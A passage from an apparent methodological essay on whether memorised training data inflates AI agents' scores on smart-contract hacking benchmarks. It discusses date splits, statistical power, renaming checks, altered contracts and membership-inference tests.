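The agents in the table's five setups identified the flaws in the new hacks in 52 of 103 graded detection runs, so not having read about the flaw can't be the only reason all 110 exploit attempts failed. Peng and colleagues report that the agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the chain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions. Others couldn't combine the token approvals, flash loans and changes to the contracts' state that a profitable attack required.

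A memorized exploit could help with those steps, and some contest reports include a working test of the attack. Memorization may therefore have raised the exploit scores on EVMbench and contributed to the fall. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of it.

GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit scores also differed between teams on the same EVMbench tasks, from 72.2 percent in the builders' own runs to between 41.4 and 49.7 percent in the retest, depending on its reasoning setting. Training data can't explain this gap of at least 22 points if both teams ran the same model. Peng and colleagues accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other providers, and say they can't fully rule out that it supplied something different. Zhou nevertheless contrasted EVMbench's 72 percent with the retest's zero in a post quoted in The Block's *'Replacing humans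 is not close'* (2026). The retest's own EVMbench scores are a better baseline because the same team ran both tests. The Block's article includes no response from OpenAI or Paradigm.

### Why SCONE-bench found the opposite

In the May 2026 SCONE-bench update, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 hacks reported after 1 January 2026. The retest's 22 hacks are from almost the same period, but no agent exploited any of them. For a single agent, zero out of 22 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15 percent. All 110 attempts cover the same 22 hacks, so combining them adds less information than 110 independent attempts would.

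Mythos Preview came out after the retest, so some of the difference probably reflects a stronger model. A stronger model can't explain the earlier SCONE-bench result, because Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 hacks from after 1 June 2025 there, while the newer Opus 4.6 exploited none in the retest.

The number of attempts explains part of this. SCONE-bench counts the best of eight attempts, while the retest allowed one. If Opus 4.5 had the same chance on every hack, its score of 65 percent would correspond to about 12 percent per attempt. An agent with that success rate would fail all 22 single attempts about 6 percent of the time. If some hacks were easier than others, the average chance per attempt would be higher, and 22 failures would be even less likely. Bad luck might explain a zero for one strong agent, but Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex all scored zero. The time limits don't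 favor SCONE-bench by much, since its eight one-hour attempts add up to slightly more than the retest's six hours.

SCONE-bench also gives agents more help. It puts the source code and balances in the prompt and provides 1,000,000 ETH or BNB to spend and a tool for routing swaps, so agents can skip much of the preparation and usually don't need a flash loan. Peng and colleagues don't report their agents' starting balance, but they say the agents had to prepare the tokens themselves. Agents in the retest got stuck partly because of this kind of preparation.

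The profit requirement doesn't explain the conflict, because SCONE-bench's is the stricter of the two. The forked chain can't be the whole reason either, because SCONE-bench uses one too. Huang and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 on forked chains in CyberChainBench, where the model made 37 percent of the real attacker's profit on average. It had important advantages there: the prompt named the vulnerable function and the type of flaw, a tool reported the profit from each trial exploit, and many of the hacks were old enough to be in its training data.

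The hacks in SCONE-bench may also have been easier. They come from DeFiHackLabs, whose volunteers may tend to choose attacks that are simple to reproduce. Peng and colleagues required attacks to be reproducible but don't report replaying the original attacks through their own grader, so some of the 22 hacks might be impossible to exploit in their harness. One involves a race to initialize a newly deployed contract, and whether an agent can win it could depend on the exact block where the fork starts.

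Another possible difference is whether agents could look up reports of the hacks during the test. The retest kept EVMbench's isolated containers, but neither Xiao and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues rule out internet access for SCONE-bench's agents, and reports of the hacks were public by the time the agents ran.

### An experiment to resolve the conflict

Both teams have published their tasks and software, so a tester could run each set of hacks in both harnesses. The tester would first replay the real attacks and exclude any hack whose known solution either harness rejects. The tester could then run Opus 4.6, whose training data ended before either set of hacks, with network access blocked. Eight attempts at each of the 34 hacks in both harnesses would take 544 runs. Recording the result of each attempt would show how much of the difference comes from the number of attempts.

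If Opus 4.6 solved many of the retest's 22 hacks in SCONE-bench's harness but few in the retest's original harness, the harness would be the main cause. The tester could then remove the starting funds, the information in the prompt and the swap tool one at a time to find out which matters. If the model solved SCONE-bench's 12 hacks in both harnesses and failed on the 22 in both, the retest's hacks would be harder.

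To find out whether memory contributed to the fall in exploitation, the tester would also need older hacks from the same archives, chosen by the same criteria and dating from well before Opus 4.6's cutoff. If the model failed on those too, the retest's zero would reflect how hard real hacks are to exploit in that harness, whether or not the model had read about them. If it solved many of the older hacks and none of the new ones, memory would be a likely explanation, provided the two groups were equally hard.

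## What a gap between older and newer hacks shows

A gap is an agent's score on older tasks minus its score on newer ones. It can arise because the model remembers the older hacks, because the newer ones are harder to solve, or by chance. Huang and colleagues report scores for both groups on CyberChainBench. Their agents identified the flaw much less often in newer hacks. The only exploit score they report by date also fell, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Neither result establishes how much the models remembered.

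### CyberChainBench's three tasks

Huang and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness. The detection task covers all 541 hacks. The agent gets a contract's address and a block number, and must name the function at fault and choose one of five flaw types. It scores 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. The function at fault is the one that a minimal repair would change, which may differ from the one the attacker called.

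The exploit task covers 200 of the hacks. The agent starts with the function and the flaw type, and has up to 30 minutes to test and revise its script. Its score is the profit from its best attempt as a share of the real attacker's profit.

The patch task covers only 94 hacks because it requires a contract the project could upgrade, public source code and a record of legitimate use. The agent also receives the attack transaction. Its repair passes if the replayed attack fails or makes less than 1 percent of the original profit, and if past legitimate transactions still work. The second condition prevents an agent from passing by disabling the contract. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks, but only 1.1 percent of its repairs also kept the contract usable.

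GPT-5.5 had the best detection and exploit scores, 37.5 and 43.7 percent, and repaired 23.4 percent of the contracts.

### Could the falls be chance?

Huang and colleagues compared 455 hacks from before 2025 with 86 from 2025 or later. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3 percent on the older hacks and 20.9 percent on the newer ones. A test of this difference starts with the counts, which are 165 successes out of 455 and 18 out of 86, or 183 out of 541 (33.8 percent) combined. If the date made no difference, 33.8 percent would be the best estimate for both groups.

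The next step is to work out how far apart two groups of these sizes typically land by luck. This is the standard error of the difference:

√(0.338 × 0.662 × (1/455 + 1/86)) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

The actual fall is 15.3 points before rounding, or about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 6 times in 1,000.

| Score | Older hacks | Newer hacks | Fall in points | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
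|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, detection | 36.3% | 20.9% | 15.3 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detection | 39.1% | 26.7% | 12.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.7, exploit | 44.9% | 38.8% | 6.1 | about 7 | 0.9 |

The group sizes in the exploit row are inferred, because the scores by date come without them. Opus 4.7 averaged 42.3 percent over all 200 exploit tasks, which fits a split of about 114 older and 86 newer hacks. Because the exploit score averages shares between 0 and 1 instead of counting successes, the formula above gives the largest possible standard error, 7.1 points. The true standard error is probably close to that, since most runs made either nothing or nearly the full profit.

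The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in exploit scores runs from a rise of about 8 points to a fall of about 20, so it includes a fall as large as the one in detection. The patch scores are even less informative. If the 94 patch tasks have the same share of newer hacks as the whole benchmark, only about 15 are newer, and a fall of 6 points would be about half a standard error.

These calculations treat the hacks as independent, but they may not be if some of the hacked contracts share copied code. If the 86 newer hacks contained only 60 distinct problems, the fall in detection for Opus 4.7 would shrink to about 2.4 standard errors, which would still be unlikely to happen by chance.

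### Why detection might fall more than exploitation

Huang and colleagues attribute the larger detection gap to what each task requires. People have written more about the older hacks, and their write-ups describe the flaw type and the function. A model that remembers those facts can pass the detection task, which requires only a classification, but it still has to write code to pass the exploit task. This fits the evidence from other tests that models recall a flaw more easily than a whole attack. But the exploit code was also public, since every hack in the benchmark came from a runnable script in DeFiHackLabs.

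The exploit gap may instead be small because the task's prompt already supplies the function and the flaw type, so an agent gains nothing by remembering them. In that case, the gap would be small even if the model had memorized the label of every older hack, and it would not be evidence that code is harder to remember than facts. If this explanation is right, the gap should also be small on the patch task, which supplies even more of the answer.

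Feedback could also narrow the gap between older and newer hacks on the exploit task. An agent that can test a script repeatedly may be able to make up for what it doesn't remember, whereas in the detection task no tool tells the agent whether its answer is right.

The two falls may not really differ, however. Detection fell by 15.3 points and exploitation by 6.1, and the 9.2-point difference is only about 1.1 standard errors if the two falls are independent. Only one fall is statistically significant, but that doesn't make them significantly different from each other. The two tasks also use different sets of older hacks. The exploit task includes only a quarter of the 455, so its gap depends on which hacks are in that quarter.

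A tester could check whether the hints kept the gap small by rerunning the exploit task without giving the function and flaw type. If the gap stayed small, that explanation would be much less plausible. If the gap grew, the hints had been masking a difference between older and newer hacks, which might come from recall of the older ones or from the newer flaws being harder to find.

An easier check would use results Huang and colleagues already have. Opus 4.7 named the right function in 47.5 percent of all hacks and the right type in 55.8 percent. Write-ups generally agree on the function but often label the type differently, as with SafeMoon. If the model is recalling write-ups, its function score should fall more than its type score on newer hacks. A larger fall in the type score would suggest that the gap comes from the labels or the mix of flaws.

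### Other causes of a gap

Projects may have fixed the simplest flaws over time, leaving attackers with more complicated ones that are harder to detect. GPT-5.4 graded each CyberChainBench hack as easy, medium or hard from its script, and these grades put a rough limit on how much of the gap difficulty could explain. Opus 4.7 detected 36.2 percent of the easy flaws, 34.1 percent of the medium ones and 26.2 percent of the hard ones. Even if all of the roughly 60 hard hacks were in the newer group and the rest of that group were medium, these rates would produce a gap of only 6 or 7 points, less than half of the actual gap.

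For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corresponding rates are 44.1, 36.9 and 19.7 percent, and the same extreme arrangement would produce a gap of about 16 points, more than the actual 12.4. The hard hacks are unlikely to be so concentrated. The grades are also a poor measure of how hard a flaw is to find, because they are based on estimates of how long someone would need to write the exploit. Even on the exploit tasks, the grades don't match the order of difficulty for Opus 4.7, which scored higher on medium hacks (46.3 percent) than on easy ones (41.8 percent).

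Mathematics competitions show more clearly how difficulty can interfere with a date split. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared three models' scores on problems from before and after each model's cutoff. All the models did better on the older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results were mixed or reversed on the European Girls' and Asian Pacific olympiads. A model's cutoff is the same for every competition, so some of these differences probably reflect how hard each year's problems were.

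The newer hacks may differ from the older ones in ways unrelated to difficulty grades. Detection scores will fall if the newer group has more contracts without source code or more accounting errors. Without source code, the agent has only bytecode and must identify the function by a short code instead of a name. Accounting errors matter because the most common mistake across models is to label them as price manipulation. A tester can check for these differences by comparing older and newer hacks within each flaw type, and separately for contracts with and without posted source.

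A recent hack may be less documented than an older one, with an alert and a script but no detailed postmortem yet. By Anthropic's dates, Opus 4.7's training data covers nearly all of the 86 "newer" hacks, so its 15-point fall can't be explained simply by whether a hack could have been in that data. Memory may still have contributed if its training data included five accounts of a typical 2023 hack but only one of a typical 2025 hack.

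Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested for this by running GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on programming problems that two websites had released over many years and counting how often each problem appeared on GitHub. After adjusting for difficulty rating, they found that more GitHub mentions went with higher success only for problems released before the training cutoff. If popular problems were easier for some reason other than contamination, the same pattern should have appeared in the newer problems too.

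A benchmark builder could do the same with the number of write-ups per hack. Large thefts attract more coverage, so the analysis should control for the size of the loss. The builder would also have to count only write-ups published by the model's training cutoff, since people have had longer to write about older hacks.

**Labeling errors.** An agent that gives the right answer scores zero if the label is wrong. The AI agent that first filled in CyberChainBench's labels consulted published analyses, which are scarcer for recent hacks, so any errors that remained after the manual review may be more common in the newer group. OpenZeppelin found invalid labels in EVMbench.

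If Opus 4.7 had the same underlying detection rate on both groups, 36.3 percent, about 42 percent of the newer labels would have to be wrong, in addition to any errors in the older ones, to bring the score down to 20.9 percent. That is hard to believe after a manual review of every case. A more plausible 10 percent would lower the score by less than 4 points.

None of these causes easily explains the whole fall in Opus 4.7's score by itself, but several together could. Finding the same fall in other models would not show which causes were responsible, because all ten configurations faced the same 86 hacks and a harder group of hacks would lower all their scores.

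A confidence interval doesn't account for these causes either. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's predictions from before and after its cutoff and found a difference of 1.6 points, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. According to the paper, this interval can't bound the effect of contamination, because the two periods also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. Similarly, the interval for the fall in Opus 4.7's detection on CyberChainBench, about 6 to 25 points, covers the whole fall, whatever caused it.

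### Why a gap of zero does not rule out recall

A small sample can miss a real gap. *CyberGym* (2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws in ordinary software, mostly by giving them a short description of a flaw and asking for an input that crashes the program. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7 percent of flaws disclosed before its cutoff and 5.6 percent of those disclosed after it. The paper reports no statistically significant difference and describes the impact of contamination as limited. But the later group had only 8 successes in 142 tasks, and the confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 8 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to one that accounts for most of the older score.

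The follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E*, has the same problem. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7 percent on older tasks to 13.0 percent on newer ones, but they call the two rates statistically indistinguishable, with p-values of 0.16 and 0.19. Those values imply that the newer group had only about 46 tasks, so the test would usually have missed any fall smaller than about 12 points, more than half of the older score.

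The effects of recall and difficulty can also cancel out. If memory raises the agent's score on older hacks by 10 points but their greater difficulty lowers it by 10, the agent will score the same on older and newer hacks. This could happen if volunteers reproduced the most famous and complicated attacks of earlier years but have lately added many small, simple ones.

The gap also depends on the form of the question. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of questions made from the same scientific papers. For the first kind, a language model turned the papers' theorems into problems with several steps. The eight models tested scored an average of 2.2 points higher on these problems when the papers came from after their training cutoffs. The second kind asked models to fill in words missing from a paper's abstract. Scores on these questions were usually lower for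 newer papers, by roughly 4 to 5 points in one set of papers and 1 to 2 in another.

Zhang and colleagues then chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish that data. They used a statistical method to estimate which training documents most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked as most influential for 77.5 percent of the fill-in questions but only 17.5 percent of the rewritten problems. They conclude that a model can train on papers and still show no gap on questions made from them.

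This supports the idea that, of CyberChainBench's first two tasks, detection is more exposed to contamination, because naming a function resembles filling in a missing word. It also means that a zero gap could have two explanations, even when difficulty is equal and the sample is large. The material may not have been in the model's training data, or the model may have trained on it without being able to use it on that kind of task. The second case doesn't distort the score at hand, but it may distort scores on another task built from the same hacks.

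Finally, the gap can be zero because the model's training data covered both groups. This can happen when the boundary between them is too early, as it is for Opus 4.7, or when the newer contracts contain copied flaws that people had explained years before.

### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

A better design separates difficulty from exposure by comparing two models with different training cutoffs. The tester runs both models on hacks from before the earlier cutoff and on hacks from between the two cutoffs. Reports of the earlier hacks could be in both models' training data, but reports of the later ones could be only in the newer model's. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

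| | Hacks both models could have seen | Hacks only the newer model could have seen | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Newer model | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The newer model could have seen reports on both groups of hacks, so its 5-point fall estimates how much harder the second group is. If the extra difficulty also lowers the older model's score by 5 points, the remaining 10 points of that model's fall come from not having seen the reports. The comparison uses only the falls, so the newer model's higher scores don't affect it.

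Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses it to measure memorization during training, by comparing how a model's performance changes on text it has trained on and on text it hasn't. The method assumes that performance on both kinds of text would have changed in the same way without the training. Here, it assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally.

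CyberChainBench contains a rough version of this comparison. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* page lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so that model is unlikely to have read about most of the 86 newer hacks, whereas Opus 4.7 could have read about nearly all of them. If reading about them helped, Opus 4.7's detection score should have fallen less than Gemini's from older to newer hacks, but it fell 3 points more. This is weak evidence against recall as the main cause of the detection gap. The interval for the benefit of exposure, assuming the two models' results are independent, runs from −17 to 11 points, and the models come from different developers and ran in different harnesses.

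#### Does difficulty affect both models equally?

The assumption often fails when one model is much stronger. On CyberChainBench's exploit task, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score almost the same on easy hacks, 39.8 and 40.3 percent. On medium hacks, GPT-5.5 rises to 50.5 percent and DeepSeek falls to 36.9. If a tester's first group contained only easy hacks and the second only medium ones, the tester would attribute about 14 points to exposure, even if neither model remembered anything.

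Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ran into this problem with general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They grouped 69 models by whether each could have seen a benchmark in training. Only a few old, weak models could not have, and on one mathematics benchmark the estimated effect of exposure changed from positive to negative depending on how they weighted the questions. The estimate was stable only for a benchmark from the middle of the period, for which the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

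A tester can check the assumption in several ways:

1. Split the hacks from before both cutoffs into an earlier and a later half. Both models could have seen all of them, so the newer model's lead should be about the same in each half. Hacks from after both cutoffs allow the same check with neither model exposed.
2. Repeat the comparison separately for easy, medium and hard hacks, then average the results with the same weights for both groups.
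3. Repeat the calculation with odds instead of percentage points. In the illustration, the newer model's fall from 60 to 55 percent corresponds to a fall from 45 to 40 percent for the older model, so the estimate is still 10 points. If the newer model had instead gone from 95 to 93 percent, the estimate would be 13 points by the first method and about 6 by the second, because a model close to 100 percent has little room to show that tasks got harder.

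The first check is a negative control, a comparison in which the effect of interest should be absent. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses one to audit public benchmarks, with a private set of questions that no model can have seen. It also reports how its conclusion changes as the private set becomes less comparable to the public one. A tester can do the same here. If the newer model's lead shifts by 4 points between two halves that should match, the tester might allow for an error of 4 points either way and report an estimated exposure effect of 10 points as 6 to 14 points, before adding sampling error. If the lead shifts by 10 points or more, that range would include zero, and the tester couldn't conclude that exposure had any effect.

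#### The controlled version

Random assignment would remove the need to assume that older and newer hacks are equally hard. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 new programming tasks, each of which depends on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh then trained two versions of the same model on opposite halves of these facts. For every task, one version had seen the answer and the other hadn't, and neither half was systematically harder. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the programming language.

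These figures don't apply directly to hacks. Singh's models chose among four options and could only guess without the private fact, whereas an agent can find a contract's flaw by reading the code. His training also repeated each fact many times. But someone with an open-weight model could copy the design by training two versions on postmortems of opposite halves of a benchmark, keeping all accounts of a copied flaw in the same half. This would measure how much training on postmortems helps that model, but it would not show what a closed model was trained on.

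### How many tasks a comparison needs

A tester should work out the required number of tasks before running the test. The usual standard is 80 percent power, which gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. Xiao and Cheng give the rule that the smallest effect a test can detect with this power is 2.8 times its standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for 80 percent power.

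For a fall from 45 to 30 percent with equal groups, the number of tasks per group is

2.8² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.15² = 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225 ≈ 160

The number rises steeply for smaller falls:

| Fall | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 45% to 25% | about 85 |
| 45% to 30% | about 160 |
| 45% to 35% | about 370 |
| 45% to 40% | about 1,530 |

Newer hacks are scarce, and having many older ones only partly makes up for this. With CyberChainBench's 455 older hacks, a tester would need about 90 newer ones to detect a fall in score from 45 to 30 percent. Even with unlimited older hacks, the tester would need about 74. CyberChainBench's 86 newer hacks are therefore almost enough to reveal a 15-point gap in its detection comparison. Its exploit comparison has fewer older hacks and could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points or more.

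Running each task several times helps less than adding tasks. Repeated runs average out luck within a task, but if an agent always solves some hacks and never solves others, ten runs of each give no more information than one.

The two-model comparison has less bias but needs more data, because it subtracts one uncertain fall from another. To detect the 10-point exposure effect in the illustration, a tester would need about 740 tasks per group if the models' results were unrelated. But both models attempt the same hacks and tend to succeed on the same ones. A correlation of 0.5 between their results cuts the number to about 370. Repeated runs help more here than with a single model, because comparing two models on the same hack removes much of the variation in difficulty, so luck accounts for a larger share of the remaining noise.

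Few benchmarks could supply that many newer hacks. CyberChainBench's 86 accumulated over about 14 months, or roughly six a month. Even with all 455 older hacks in the comparison, a tester would need about 310 hacks that happened between the two cutoffs. At that rate, collecting them would take more than four years.

The choice of models makes the shortage worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 suit a comparison in other respects because they come from the same developer, Huang and colleagues have run both in the same harness, and their overall detection scores are close, at 30.9 and 33.8 percent. But by Anthropic's dates their training data ends only five months apart, which leaves perhaps 30 hacks in the window. With so few, the comparison could reliably detect only an exposure effect of about 25 points or more. Under the strictest dating rule there is no window, because Opus 4.6 came out in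 February 2026, after Opus 4.7's training data ends.

Models further apart in time have a longer window, but they also tend to differ more in ability, so difficulty is less likely to affect them equally. Testers can partly avoid this trade-off by pooling results from several pairs of neighboring models, each with its own window. Published results for each hack and run would allow this without new experiments, provided the harnesses and scoring rules match.

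## Checks that do not depend on dates

Comparisons by date need more new hacks than most benchmarks have, and even a correct split can leave the answer in the training data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that CyberChainBench's date split can't fully rule out contamination from overlapping write-ups. A tester can check whether a model is recalling a hack without using dates by altering the contract, asking the model about the hack directly, or testing it on unpublished flaws.

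### Renaming

In a renaming check, the tester replaces the project, function and variable names, deletes the comments, and runs the same tasks again. These changes don't affect how the contract behaves, so an agent that works only from the code's logic should score about the same. An agent that recognizes SafeMoon by name and remembers a postmortem should do worse.

Names help a model understand what code is for even if it has never seen the code, so a lower score after renaming doesn't prove recall. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked GPT-4o to summarize a Python program for the game Minesweeper. The model identified the game when the program had its original names, but when the names were meaningless, it described the code line by line and never said what the program was. Across a set of such programs, its summaries scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names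 and 58.7 without them.

Le and colleagues also had models predict a program's output, a task for which names shouldn't matter. They tried four kinds of replacement names on 96 solutions to programming-contest problems. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Original names | Numbered placeholders | Lookalike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
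| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

All four versions remove the original names, so each should block recall to about the same extent. But GPT-4o lost 14 points with lookalike strings (names made of characters that are hard to tell apart) and less than 1 point with misleading names. Most of the larger loss must come from the code becoming harder to read, so a test using only lookalike strings would greatly overestimate the effect of recall. The smallest drop in each row is a better guide to how much recall could have contributed. It is under 1 point for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and about 5 points for the other two models.

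The evidence on Solidity is weaker still. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on code in several languages, including 128 short Solidity files. GPT-4o obfuscated the code, which means it rewrote the code to be harder to read without changing what it does. A flaw counted as detected if the tested model's report included the right type of flaw. These are the detection rates for five of the models.

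| Model | Original | Renamed | Comments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 84% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's output | 59% | 52% | 57% |
| Qwen 14B trained on R1's output | 52% | 55% | 56% |

Renaming lowered four of the five rates by 3 to 7 points and raised the fifth, but falls of this size could be chance. Over all the models and all 12 kinds of rewriting, 10.7 percent of the Solidity results went from detected to missed and 8.1 percent from missed to detected. If renaming flips results about this often, the standard error of a change over 128 files is nearly 4 points, so only a fall of more than about 7.5 points would be hard to attribute to chance. A tester should report gains and losses separately, since a small net change can result from many flips in both directions.

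Names can also reveal the flaw to a model that has no memory of a hack. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) used 88 pairs of small Solidity contracts, each with one flawed contract and one nearly identical contract without the flaw. In the original files, the file name or a function name stated the flaw. Averaged over 15 models, three of them in two versions, the detection rate was 52 percent with these names and 31 percent after renaming. The models also wrongly reported the flaw in 29 percent of the flawless contracts before renaming and 23 percent afterwards. The fall in detection is much larger than in the other Solidity test, but it reflects the removal of labels from the code rather than any memory of a famous attack.

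Giving agents only bytecode is the most extreme form of renaming, since bytecode has no comments or variable names. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, asked agents to explain the flaws in 387 hacked contracts from SCONE-bench. On the 341 contracts that hold their own code instead of forwarding calls elsewhere, GPT 5.5 gave a complete explanation for 28 percent with source code and 9 percent with bytecode. GLM 5.2 fell from 32 to 13 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 from 14 to 7 percent. Bytecode is much harder to read, so these drops are weak evidence about memorization.

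The scores with source code are more informative. The agents had the original names and full code of contracts whose hacks all had public scripts, yet they failed to explain the flaw completely in 68 to 86 percent of cases. The scoring was strict, since a complete explanation required two or three specific facts. Counting partly correct answers raises the three models' scores to between 32 and 55 percent, but models that could easily recall a postmortem on seeing a contract should have done much better.

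Two changes make a renaming check more useful. The tester can first remove only what identifies the project, such as its name, token symbol, web links and address, and leave words like "burn" and "withdraw" in place. Identifying details have little to do with how the code works, so a drop in score at this stage is stronger evidence of recall. The tester can also rename a control group of contracts that no postmortem describes. If scores drop 15 points on the contracts with postmortems and 10 on the control group, only about 5 points need to be attributed to recall.

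Renaming a public function on a forked chain breaks calls from other contracts, because they call the function by a short code derived from its name. It is easiest to leave public function names unchanged. Either way, the tester should confirm that the original exploit still works on the renamed contract.

If renaming doesn't lower a model's score, that doesn't rule out contamination. The model may still recognize a contract by an unusual constant or the arrangement of its functions, which renaming doesn't change.

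### Altered contracts

A stronger check changes the contract so that the remembered answer is wrong. The tester fixes the well-known flaw, adds a different one, and leaves the rest of the contract unchanged. A model that still reports the old flaw is probably remembering it, because the code no longer contains it.

SafeMoon would make a good case. The tester repairs its burn function so that callers can destroy only their own tokens. If the contract also has a function that lets only the owner choose who receives trading fees, the tester removes that restriction so that anyone can redirect the fees. Before testing a model, the tester runs the published burn attack to check that it fails, and a new exploit to check that the planted flaw can be used.

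If the agent then reports that anyone can burn the pool's tokens, it more likely drew on the published accounts than on the code. If it reports only the fee function, it has read the code, though it may also have remembered the burn flaw, looked there first and noticed the repair. The transcript can help show whether it remembered the flaw, particularly in an exploit task, where an agent working from memory may try the old sequence of calls before finding that they fail.

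No published study appears to have repaired a famous hacked contract and planted another flaw in it. Le and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary programs. They gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct output, and counted how often a model still predicted the old one. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, where a match could easily be luck. On the contest problems, GPT-4o predicted the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike strings and twice with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never did so on these problems, although it had predicted 99.3 percent of the original outputs correctly, so a nearly perfect score isn't itself a sign of memorized answers.

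GPT-4o's results also suggest that a model can memorize answers without scoring much higher because of it. Misleading names nearly eliminated the old outputs but lowered the model's score on the original inputs by less than a point. The model could apparently work out most of the answers it had memorized.

Results from altered contracts are easiest to misread when models raise false alarms. In Susan and colleagues' test, models reported a specific flaw in 23 percent of contracts that didn't have it, even after renaming, and a model could similarly flag a repaired burn function by mistake. The tester therefore needs a second copy of each repaired contract with the identifying details removed. Reports of the old flaw are evidence of recall only to the extent that they are more frequent on the recognizable copy than on the stripped one.

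A rewrite can also change more than the tester intended. *Prompt to Pwn* used language models to update old test contracts to a recent version of Solidity. In the updated set, some reentrancy and denial-of-service attacks showed up as overflows or failed transactions instead. The researchers compared each contract by hand with its original and excluded those that no longer matched. Altered versions of hacked contracts need the same check, preferably by someone who didn't make the changes.

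### Name-only questions

The easiest check is to give the model a project's name, without any code, and ask what flaw the project's contract had. If a model without web access answers "SafeMoon's burn function let anyone destroy other people's tokens", it must have learned this from a published account. The tester doesn't need a forked chain and can ask this question about every task in a benchmark in an afternoon.

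When a model is asked how a named project was hacked, its answer has to be specific enough to rule out a guess. CyberChainBench uses only five flaw types, so a model that picks one at random will be right about a fifth of the time. The project's name may improve those odds by revealing that it is a lending market or a copy of Compound v2. Correctly naming the function involved is better evidence that the model remembers the hack than naming the flaw type, and giving the attack's steps in order is better still. To measure guessing, the tester can ask the same question about invented projects and real ones that have never been hacked. A model that confidently describes flaws in those too is making up at least some of its answers.

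An address is almost impossible to guess because it is a string of random characters. But models may be poor at remembering such strings, so a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model has not seen a report of the attack. The tester should ask about the address and the name in separate conversations, and count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model may refuse to discuss an attack even when it could answer correctly.

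Correct answers show which tasks are contaminated, but not whether contamination affected the score, because the agent may not connect what it memorized about SafeMoon with the code it is reading. Failure to answer correctly is also inconclusive, because the code could trigger a memory that the name doesn't. Testers can partly address this by showing the model the contract without its identifying details and asking which project it came from.

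Testers can still use the results to sort tasks, reporting an agent's score separately for hacks the model could describe from the name alone and hacks it couldn't. The two groups will differ in fame and probably in difficulty, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure recall. The score on hacks the model couldn't describe is still a better guide to how the agent would do on a new contract.

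### Statistical tests of training data

Researchers have also tried to determine from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data, which is called membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and training on a text tends to raise those probabilities. The simplest test averages them over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of training. Another uses only the least probable pieces, because a model can predict boilerplate even if it wasn't trained on the text. A third compares the text's probability with those of slightly changed versions, to separate text the model has memorized from text that is merely easy to predict.

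*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested how well such methods work on source code. The organizers gave entrants files from the known training data of StarCoder2, an open model for code, and other files that were neither in that data nor close copies of anything in it. To select these files, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words and kept only the files it got wrong. Without this step, a method could succeed just because one group was newer or used different vocabulary. The final test used unseen files and included a second model, Mellum, that entrants hadn't worked with.

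Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a file from the training data above a file from outside it, so guessing gives 50 percent. The better of the two entries, SERSEM, scored 77.3 percent on StarCoder2 and 75.3 percent on Mellum. The other entry and three standard methods scored between 56 and 61 percent.

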